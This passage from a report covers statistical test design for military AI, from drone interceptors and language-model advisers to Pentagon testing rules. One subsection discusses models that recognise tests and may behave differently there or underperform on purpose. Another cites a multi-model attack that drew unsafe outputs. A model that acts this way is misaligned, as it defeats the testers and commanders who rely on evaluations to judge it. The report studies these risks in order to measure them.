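The roundabout fault shows that testers don't have to name every failure in advance, because interactions among many simulated vehicles and roads can produce situations nobody listed. But the simulator already included the roads, the vehicles and the ways they could behave. Adaptive search therefore helps more with combinations that a fixed design leaves out than with factors its planners never thought of.

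### Approving a plan without a list of runs

Adaptive tests are hard to reconcile with a system in which the test director approves the plan before testing begins and testers must consult before departing from it. The director can't check whether the runs cover the important conditions if they haven't been chosen yet. Testers could also steer the runs toward conditions in which the system does well and say that earlier results justified the choice.

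An adaptive test plan can fix the rule for selecting runs in advance, instead of the runs themselves. It can specify the parameters and their ranges, the initial design, the metamodel, the acquisition function, the maximum number of runs and the stopping rule. The slides for *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Seif, Yang and colleagues, 2024) show a small example, with a cost formula, entropy as the measure of uncertainty, and a rule to stop when entropy falls below 0.01. If testers also record the software version and the random seed, an auditor can recompute every choice from the results. Testers then have less room to steer the test than under a conventional plan that lets them improvise when the weather changes.

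The official would still want something like a power calculation. To provide one, testers could plant known failures in a simulated system, apply the selection rule many times and report how often it finds them within the budget.

Testers who check repeatedly for an effect and stop as soon as they see one are more likely to get a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 95 percent confidence, the chance rises from 5 to about 14 percent. Testers can correct for this, but only if they set the schedule of checks in advance.

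Testers on a live range have to book crews, aircraft and targets long before they know which condition will score highest. A practical plan might therefore commit two-thirds of the runs to a balanced design and hold the rest for one or two adaptive batches, chosen from conditions the range can set up at short notice. The balanced part would give officials the estimates of factor effects they are used to, whatever the later batches find. If the runs point to an unlisted factor, such as shadows, the approved rule cannot vary it, and the testers will have to take a new plan to the test director.

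## Do designed experiments work for systems that make decisions?

A decision model's actions affect the input it receives next, unlike a perception model's answers about images. When a drone turns left, its camera shows a different part of the sky, and its next decision depends on what is there. One run of such a system is a *trajectory*, a chain of inputs and actions. The conditions that testers set at the start determine only part of it.

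### What the starting conditions leave open

When testing a learned agent that flies a fighter against one opponent, testers can set the scenario factors, such as the starting distance, the angle between the aircraft, and day or night. They partly control the opponent, because they can script its moves or tell a human pilot to evade without specifying how. They don't control the agent's choices, such as which way it turns first.

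Analysts can record that first turn in every run, so it is tempting to treat it as another factor. Suppose the agent wins 90 percent of engagements in which it turns toward the opponent and 30 percent of those in which it turns away, by day and by night alike:

| | Runs in which the agent turns toward the opponent | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 78% |
| Night | 20% | 42% |

Darkness lowers the agent's performance by 36 points because the agent turns the wrong way more often at night. An analyst who adds the turn to the regression will compare night runs with day runs that had the same turn, and will wrongly conclude that darkness has no effect. Analysts should include as factors only the conditions that testers assign before the run, and treat the agent's choices as responses, which can help explain the result.

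If testers assign day and night at random, the difference in win rates is an unbiased estimate of the effect of darkness, however complicated the sequence of decisions in each run. This is the main reason to think designed experiments can still work here. They may need more runs, though, because small early differences can grow. In the tests of underwater vehicles, moving one obstacle by a hundredth of a map unit changed the outcome of the mission.

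### A learned interceptor in simulation and in flight

The best-known flights of learned agents used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes several sorties against simulated adversaries in a DARPA program. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the aircraft did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes another trial, in September 2024, in which the same aircraft completed all 14 test points. A human was flying in that trial, and the software under test only kept the aircraft within safety limits.

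In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) report both their factors and their runs for a much smaller aircraft. They trained a neural network to steer a drone into another drone using a single camera. In simulation, they varied six factors one at a time: the target's speed, its acceleration, the wind, the length of camera dropouts, the starting distance and the angle of approach. They ran 144 engagements per condition and counted each as a success if the interceptor came within 3 m of the target.

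The angle of approach mattered most. The network intercepted 83.3 percent of targets in a tail chase, 47.2 percent at 45 degrees and 57.6 percent head-on. A straight line drawn between the two extremes would have put the 45-degree rate between 58 and 83 percent. The gap between 45 degrees and head-on is less than two standard errors, so the lowest point may lie elsewhere. The network had trained mainly on tail chases, which probably explains part of the drop. But a classical controller that steers at the target fell even further, to 29.2 percent at 45 degrees and 34.0 percent head-on, so the geometry itself is also hard.

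The 29 conditions took 4,176 engagements for each controller. A two-level full factorial in six factors has 64 cells, so about the same number of engagements would have put 65 in each cell. That design would have shown whether a fast target makes a head-on approach even harder, but it would have needed extra runs at intermediate angles to find the drop at 45 degrees.

They then flew the interceptor against three kinds of target:

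| Target | Engagements | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 |
| Real drone, evading | 6 | 3 |

For the virtual targets, software calculated where a target would appear in the camera image and passed that position to the network. This separated control errors from perception errors, which was useful because the detector later locked onto a bird or another aircraft in the first engagement with the real drone.

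Three successes in six engagements give a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 88 percent for the success rate. There were also too few flights to check the simulated effect of angle. One of three roughly head-on approaches to the moving virtual target succeeded, which is compatible with the simulated success rate of 57.6 percent and with much lower or higher rates.

The response also differed. Against the real drone, the pilots took over at close range to avoid a collision, and video frames from the three successes put the distances at about 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 m. The interceptor probably came closer than the frames show in the last two, but a live success didn't necessarily meet the simulation's 3 m standard. A matched comparison would need the same definition of success in both settings.

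The researchers aborted two runs against the moving virtual target because the interceptor steered away from it. The target-tracking software had probably produced an unreasonable distance, far outside anything in training, which caused the network to steer incorrectly. A regression on starting conditions would treat both runs as scatter, so finding the cause requires reading the flight records.

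### More opponents and more agents

Only one pilot flew the evading drone. More engagements against that pilot would improve the estimate of the agent's performance against him or her, but would show little about its performance against other pilots. If the pilot learned the agent's habits, later engagements would also be harder. A better plan would have several pilots each fly every condition, in random order.

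Courses and landscapes raise the same problem. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) tested a racing drone on 40 tracks it had not trained on, with 25 simulated runs per track from slightly different starting positions. If results on the same track had a correlation of 0.5, these 1,000 runs would provide as much information about performance on a new track as about 77 independent runs. Testers would learn more from one run on each of 100 tracks, which would take a tenth as many runs.

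When several agents work together, each one adds its own factors. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network of satellites that search for targets. It separates *local* factors, which describe one satellite, such as the condition of its sensor, from *global* ones, such as the satellites' positions, the links between them and the weather. The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four satellites, each with three two-level local factors, have 4,096 combinations before counting global factors.

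A covering array can include every pair of these local settings in seven runs, though seven runs are too few to estimate how often the network succeeds. The framework combines such arrays with designed experiments and adaptive selection, working up from components to the whole network. Testing continues after launch because the satellites keep learning.

### Factors for a system built on a language model

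Some newer decision aids are built on language models, which the Pentagon's manual for testing AI excludes. Karen O'Brien, a former Army evaluator, offers testers a starting list of factors in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025). O'Brien assumes a common arrangement in which the system looks up passages in a collection of documents and bases its answer on them.

| Group | Examples of factors |
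|---|---|
| Users | Experience, expertise, mental workload, time available |
| Prompts | Jargon, typing errors, false assumptions, several instructions at once |
| Tasks | Cognitive complexity, number of steps |
| Documents | File type, quality of the scan, tables, obsolete or contradictory content |
| System | Version and configuration of the model and the software around it |
| Answers | Number of documents needed, whether the right answer is "no" or "I don't know" |

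O'Brien warns that even for the simplest such system the factors "will quickly become infeasible to test" and that evaluators must set priorities. The paper's eight prompt factors alone have 256 combinations at two levels each. A fractional factorial design could estimate their main effects from 16 runs, but it would alias some two-factor interactions with one another. Prompt factors probably interact strongly, since a typing error, for example, is likely to do more harm in a key term than in a word like "the".

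Testers can start with paired prompts, which require less effort. They can ask each question with and without a typing error, so that differences between questions don't affect the comparison. They can also reverse a question, because a model that learned "A is B" from its training text may fail when asked about B. O'Brien recommends including enough prompts in which the user is wrong, since training on human approval encourages models to agree with people.

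The "answers" group mixes factors with responses. Testers can decide in advance that a question needs two documents, but whether the system answers consistently is a response, like the fighter agent's first turn. Trials also aren't independent if earlier prompts remain in the conversation, where they can affect later answers, so testers have to clear the conversation between trials unless they want to test a long one.

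### Tasks, wordings and repeat runs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Even with random sampling switched off, differences in computing infrastructure can change its accuracy from run to run. Yet developers often report a single average score for each model and rank the highest first, a practice Evan Miller criticized in 2024.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses multilevel logistic regression, with repeat runs grouped within questions, questions within subjects, and subjects within broader domains. The model partly pools the data, so if a system correctly answers all three questions in a subject, its estimated accuracy there is pulled from 100 percent toward the results in related subjects. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* applied HiBayES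 to tests of agents. The resulting estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the data regime than those from resampling whole clusters.

A simplified model for one system shows what the levels are for:

score = average + task + wording + task × wording + repeat-run noise

Each term after the average varies at random with its own variance. With *N* tasks, *V* wordings of each and *R* repeats of every wording, the variance of the average score is

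σ²(task)/*N* + σ²(wording)/*V* + σ²(task × wording)/(*NV*) + σ²(repeat)/(*NVR*)

Suppose the four variances are 0.12, 0.001, 0.02 and 0.05, and the budget allows 500 runs on 100 tasks. Running each task five times with the same wording gives a standard error of 0.050, while running each task once with each of five wordings gives 0.039. The variance due to wording is the smallest of the four, but it is divided only by the number of wordings, so with a single wording the standard error can't fall below 0.032 however many tasks testers add.

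An analyst who used one wording and ignored this term would report 0.039 instead of 0.050. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports much larger understatements in two applications, where the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small.

One of these was a safety benchmark in which three language models judged 141 responses from other models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Messing calculated that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5 percent, at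 120 times the cost. Operational testers who have officers score missions should run the same kind of pilot, because how harshly one officer scores could affect the results more than any factor in the design.

Repeats are often a poor use of the test budget. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 code-writing models five times on each of 99 problems. For the typical model, differences between problems accounted for about three-quarters of the variance. Even unlimited repeats would therefore make the standard error only 12 to 14 percent smaller than with a single pass through the problems. Testers still need a few repeats to find out whether the system is consistent, which matters to its users.

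Evidence on how much prompt wording matters is mixed. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Messing found accuracy between 83.9 and 85.3 percent across four wordings, and *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also found that prompts explained little of the variance. But Messing cites one study in which formatting alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy, and another in which prompt changes that preserved the meaning explained nearly half of the variance in performance.

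The small effects may be misleading, because a handful of wordings is too few to measure how much wording matters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings, where four prompts gave a confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.996 for the variance due to prompts, a factor of about 60. Messing's wordings also had to keep the task, the answer format and the scoring the same. Tired soldiers under fire will vary their prompts far more, so testers should collect wordings from real users before deciding that one wording is enough.

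### Agents in command and control

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. It promised rigorous testing. In August, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* whether existing methods could test such agents rigorously. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They concluded that agents weaken eight assumptions behind these practices. Testers assume, for example, that they can specify a system's inputs in advance, that the system stays the same between tests, and that the behavior of its parts predicts the behavior of the whole.

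Designed experiments can be harder to interpret when a system chooses its own inputs. An agent that tracks ships in an area, for example, decides which radars and reports to consult. If it consults different sources in fog, fog changes both the conditions and the information the agent receives. Richard and colleagues argue that testers can then be less confident in attributing a change in performance to the fog. If testers assign fog at random, they can still estimate its total effect, including the effect of the changed choice of sources, but they will be less sure why performance changed. A log of every query would help them look for the reason.

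Memory is a harder problem because an agent that remembers earlier watches is a different system after a month at sea, even if its software version hasn't changed. If testers erase the memory before every run, the runs are independent, but the testers are evaluating a system that no crew will use. They could instead save copies of the memory at several ages, load one at the start of each run and treat its age as a factor. Richard and colleagues describe a related method, in which researchers alter the stored memories while keeping the environment and tools constant.

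Teams of agents can also behave very differently from their members. In an experiment the study cites, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. Separate tests of the two models would have missed this extreme interaction. Real differences can also be lost in noise. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported improvement was smaller than the variation between repeat runs.

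Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims: that an agent works in a defined role and setting, that its intermediate steps are acceptable as well as its final answer, that software blocks certain forbidden actions, and that variation between runs stays within a stated range. Designed experiments are well suited to testing the first and last of these claims.

The study lists places where testing may fail but does not measure how often it does. It bases these problems on documents and the properties of agents, and it included no tests of any system. Its interviewees were chosen through personal relationships. Classified programs may already have better methods.

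### When the model can tell that it is being tested

A missile performs the same way whether or not the shot is a test, but a language model may respond to signs of a test, such as an exercise name or a village for which no database lists any inhabitants. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real case 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

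A system may recognize a test without behaving differently in it. To measure whether its behavior changes, testers can make visible signs of a test a factor in the design. They would run each mission twice, once with obvious exercise markings and once with realistic details in their place, and compare the paired results. Luettgau and colleagues mention deliberate underperformance as a condition whose effect their models could estimate.

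A large difference in behavior between the two versions would be a clear warning, but a small one would offer only limited reassurance. If the model detects that the realistic version is also a test, it may behave the same way in both and differently in war. No operational test can include a real war as a factor level, so that comparison has to come from field records.

### Scoring the mission

The Apache test compared two helicopters by scoring whole missions in which the crews made every decision, even though nobody can list everything a pilot might see. The same approach can work for a learned agent, but the results apply only to the opponents and software version tested.

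Mission scores also reflect what people do with the system. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) point out that an algorithm that is right 95 percent of the time can produce a worse team than one that is right 90 percent. If the crew catches a fifth of the first algorithm's errors and four-fifths of the second's, the teams are right 96 and 98 percent of the time, and someone who tested only the algorithms would choose the wrong one. This calculation ignores cases where the crew overrules correct advice, which would also affect a mission score.

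Helmer and colleagues expect tens of human participants at best for most systems, but detecting a 20-percentage-point change in the win rate can take about 125 runs. Testers can get more information from each mission by also scoring the trajectory, for example by measuring how long an interceptor has no view of its target. Simulated opponents allow thousands of runs. These can help testers choose the factors for the live missions and, separately, search for rare disasters that a few dozen missions would probably miss.

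The comparison with pilots has one serious weakness. Aircraft with the same software all make decisions the same way, so an enemy who finds a maneuver that defeats one can use it against all of them, whereas a trick that fools one pilot may not fool the next. A test of ten such aircraft therefore samples only one decision-maker, and its standard errors don't measure how performance would change once an enemy has studied the software.

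## What do US defense rules now ask of tests of learned systems?

Since December 2024, the Pentagon has had a separate manual for operational tests of AI, in addition to its general rules. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to justify their conclusions about performance across the whole operational space and to keep a set of test data that the developers never see. It doesn't specify how many runs they need or what result counts as passing.

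Other documents are advisory. In slides for a webinar on one of them, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, explained that instructions and manuals set out what programs must do, while guidebooks describe how to do it.

### Which systems the AI manual covers

The AI manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labeled with the right answer. The Department of Defense considers this the most mature area for operational testing. The manual would cover a vehicle detector trained on labeled photographs, for example. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", but the department plans to update it when test procedures for them mature.

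The exclusion covers many of the systems that are hardest to test, including the drone interceptor in the last section, which learned by reinforcement learning, and advisers built on language models, which are generative AI. The special requirements for data and models don't apply to these systems, but the general rules do, so testers must still find out whether a unit can accomplish its mission with them. The exclusion isn't entirely consistent, since the manual also directs planners to allow for hallucinations, which are mainly a problem of generative models.

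The manual seems not to have changed since it took effect. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (the Department of Defense's new name), shows changes to other manuals as late as 10 July 2026 but none to this one.

### Where designed experiments appear in the rules

The AI manual never mentions design of experiments. It requires "robust statistical analysis" and test methods based on the latest science, and gives three examples of such methods, all familiar from software testing:

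- *Combinatorial testing* tries combinations of input settings.
- *Differential testing* compares similar implementations and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault.
- *Fuzz testing* feeds a system random and unexpected inputs.

None of these methods estimates the effect of a factor or the failure rate in the field. CIT4DNN used differential testing on its two classifiers, but this method can't reveal an error that both make. Fuzz testing might show that a corrupted video file crashes the detector's software, but testers can't score the detector's label for random pixels.

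The Department of Defense also defines combinatorial testing loosely, as a technique that aims to test "all possible interactions" of the inputs. Taken literally, this definition would require a full factorial, not a covering array. A program that promises combinatorial testing should therefore state how many conditions it will combine at a time.

Designed experiments remain in the general rules, which also apply to AI programs. The instruction on operational testing names them as an example. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), which governs each program's overall test strategy, comes closer to what the test director requested in 2010. For every test event, the strategy must describe the response variables, the sample size and, "where appropriate", the statistical power and confidence. The manual carelessly lists "factors and levels", which are the conditions testers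 set, as examples of response variables, which are the outcomes they measure. It also canceled the test office's 2017 guidebook for test strategies, which gave detailed advice on designed experiments.

One provision helps adaptive testing by letting a strategy state the number of runs or "the process by which scope will be determined". A rule for choosing runs and a rule for stopping should fit the second option, at least at this stage of planning. The DoD instruction also requires the more detailed test plan to include information about the order of events, from which a reviewer can see whether testers intend to fly all the day missions before the night ones.

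### Data the developers never see

The AI manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers fit the model to the training data and tune it on the validation data. Developers and testers share an ordinary test dataset for measuring the finished model. The *independent test dataset* has no examples in common with the other three, and testers don't share it with the developers. It must represent operational conditions, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and include examples both like and unlike the training data. It may contain real data, synthetic data or both.

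Keeping the test data secret prevents developers from training on it, but banning shared examples does not ensure that the training and test sets are independent. The standard MSTAR training and test sets contain different images of the same patches of ground, so a model can use the background to identify the vehicle. Two frames from one video also count as different examples, though they can be nearly identical. Testers should therefore separate the datasets by place and sortie as well as by image.

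A single score for a mix of familiar and unfamiliar examples is hard to interpret because it depends on the proportion of each, which the manual doesn't set. Suppose the detector is right on 95 percent of familiar images and 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. Its score will be 88 percent if a fifth of the dataset is unfamiliar and 77.5 percent if half is. Testers should therefore report the two groups separately or weight them by an operational profile.

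Repeated use also makes a secret dataset less reliable. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent, and testers score them all on the same 300 images. If the versions make their errors independently, the highest score will average about 92.7 percent, which is 2.7 points too high. Real versions share many errors, which reduces this bias. Testers can remove it by scoring the chosen version on new images.

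The Department of Defense encourages programs to enlarge the independent dataset over time, so that it covers the operational space "with statistical significance". That phrase has no clear meaning here, because statistical significance describes estimated effects rather than datasets. A useful plan would state how precisely testers must be able to estimate the system's accuracy from the dataset in each important condition.

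The most useful rule for test design may be that program managers must ensure operational testers can see the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. Test plans must also describe how the training data relate to the test data. With this information, testers can count the combinations of conditions missing from training and record how far each test run is from the nearest training condition. For inclusion/exclusion experiments, testers would also need the developer's training code.

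### Adequacy criteria without a threshold

Each service's test agency must define criteria for judging whether an operational test of an AI system is adequate. The AI manual gives two examples. The first is the diversity of the test dataset, which the manual describes as how similar that dataset is to the training data. The second is whether the dataset includes the feature interactions that occur in the operational environment. This second criterion is close to set-difference coverage.

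Neither example comes with a number, and for the first it isn't clear whether a higher or lower value is better. A test set very similar to the training data will make the detector look good, while a very different one may contain scenes that no unit will encounter. The second measure has a clearer purpose, but testers can calculate it only for features they have recorded and for an operational environment they can describe.

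One threshold wouldn't suit every program, because the number of runs a test needs depends on how much the results vary and on the size of effect that matters. A coverage threshold could also give false assurance, since full coverage doesn't limit the failure rate.

Because the rules set no minimum, a weak plan can satisfy their wording. A program could count every video frame as an independent run, or define adequacy as coverage of single conditions and ignore combinations. A better rule would let each program choose the numbers but require it to state how many independent scenes it will test, the precision it expects in each important stratum, and the largest recurring failure the test could miss.

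The broadest requirement is that testers define the operational space, collect evidence, and "develop the rationale for system performance across ...". This resembles the characterization that Gilmore demanded in 2013, but the word "rationale" implies that nobody can test every condition. For a missile, the rationale might combine a regression model with aerodynamics. For a detector tested in snow and in mountains but never in snowy mountains, it would have to rest on simulation, the contents of the training data, or an assumption that the two conditions don't interact. The manual requires testers to combine live systems with simulation to explore the space, and the usual validation rules apply. It doesn't specify how strong the rationale must be for a condition without live data.

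Retraining gets more attention than in the older rules. Test plans must record when and how often models are trained, including during the test, and what retesting follows. Program managers must set their own criteria for new operational tests after fielding, so one program might retest after every update and another only after accuracy has visibly fallen.

| Subject | What the rules require | What they suggest | What they leave open |
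|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Statistical or related scientific methods | Designed experiments; combinatorial, differential and fuzz testing | Which method to use |
| Size of test | A stated sample size | Power and confidence, where appropriate | Minimum sample or power |
| Test data | An independent dataset hidden from developers | Enlarging it over time | Its size and share of unfamiliar examples |
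| Adequacy | Criteria chosen by the test agency | Dataset diversity, feature interactions | Any passing value |
| Operational space | Evidence and a rationale for the whole space | – | How much live evidence each region needs |
| Retraining | A plan for retesting | – | How large a change triggers it |

### What the guidebooks add

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems is more explicit than the manual about the limits of testing. It states that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because their outputs change with small changes in the input and depend in complicated ways on the training data. Designed experiments are meant to let evaluators generalize from particular tests, and these properties make that harder. The guidebook still accepts designed experiments for assessing average performance.

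It also recommends *formal methods*, which use mathematical proof to supplement physical tests. An engineer might prove, for example, that no brightness change below a certain size can change the detector's output on a given image. That would cover some of the untested conditions between test points, at least for the images the proof applies to. But the engineer has to define the permitted changes mathematically, which is easy for brightness and very hard for a condition like "any truck in a pylon's shadow".

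The guidebook is for developmental testers, who test a system while its design can still change, and it recommends involving them from the start of model development. Operational testers would benefit too, because a developmental test can try thousands of images and identify which factors are worth varying in the few dozen missions of an operational test. The first edition leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

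The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, covers systems that act physically without continuous human control. It describes itself as "not a directive". It recommends scientific test and analysis techniques, the Pentagon's umbrella term for statistical methods such as designed experiments. It also recommends adversarial testing and automated searches for outliers and performance boundaries, so it comes closest to recommending that testers combine a designed experiment with an adaptive search. It further recommends runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor watches the system and intervenes if the system approaches an unsafe state. Testers may find it easier to show that a simple monitor works than to show that a learned pilot never acts dangerously.

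This guidebook excludes decision aids that don't physically act, so it doesn't cover a language model that advises a commander. The AI manual doesn't cover such a model either, and the first edition of the AI guidebook postpones the subject. Testers of these models have to rely on the general rules and whatever they can borrow from research.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office published testing frameworks in 2024, also as guidance. They divide the work into tests of the AI model, its integration with the rest of the system, the people who use it, and the operational test. This division is useful because some tests cost much more than others. A program can run a model on thousands of stored images, use fewer trials to study how crews respond to its errors, and save the expensive missions for questions that require a whole unit. The division doesn't settle how to combine the four kinds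 of evidence, and a high score for the model can't make up for a poor one in the operational test.

### Who checks the designs

Because these rules leave so much to judgment, they depend on reviewers who can tell a good plan from a weak one. For programs on the oversight list, the DoD instruction requires testers to submit the final plan for the test director's approval at least 30 days before the test. After the test, the director's staff and the service's test agency must each analyze the data independently. The AI manual requires experts in AI and its data on each program's test team, but has no similar requirement for the director's office.

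In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found functions that were redundant, nonessential or not required by law, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs adequately.

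The service agencies still design and run the tests, so the cuts need not make any particular test worse. They mainly threaten review by the director's office, which criticized the guided rocket test and the Navy's plans. Flaws in a test of a learned system can be harder to spot. A reviewer may have to examine the training data to learn that two supposedly separate datasets show the same ground, or question how many independent scenes a large video file contains. With fewer people, the office will have to review fewer plans closely or review each one less thoroughly.

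The office has also removed public test reports from its website. Some details of a weapon's weaknesses should stay secret, since an enemy could exploit them. But when the test design is also secret, outside statisticians can't check it and other programs can't learn from its mistakes. The office could withhold the failure rates and still disclose how testers chose the factors, how many independent scenes they used and how they separated the test data from the training data.
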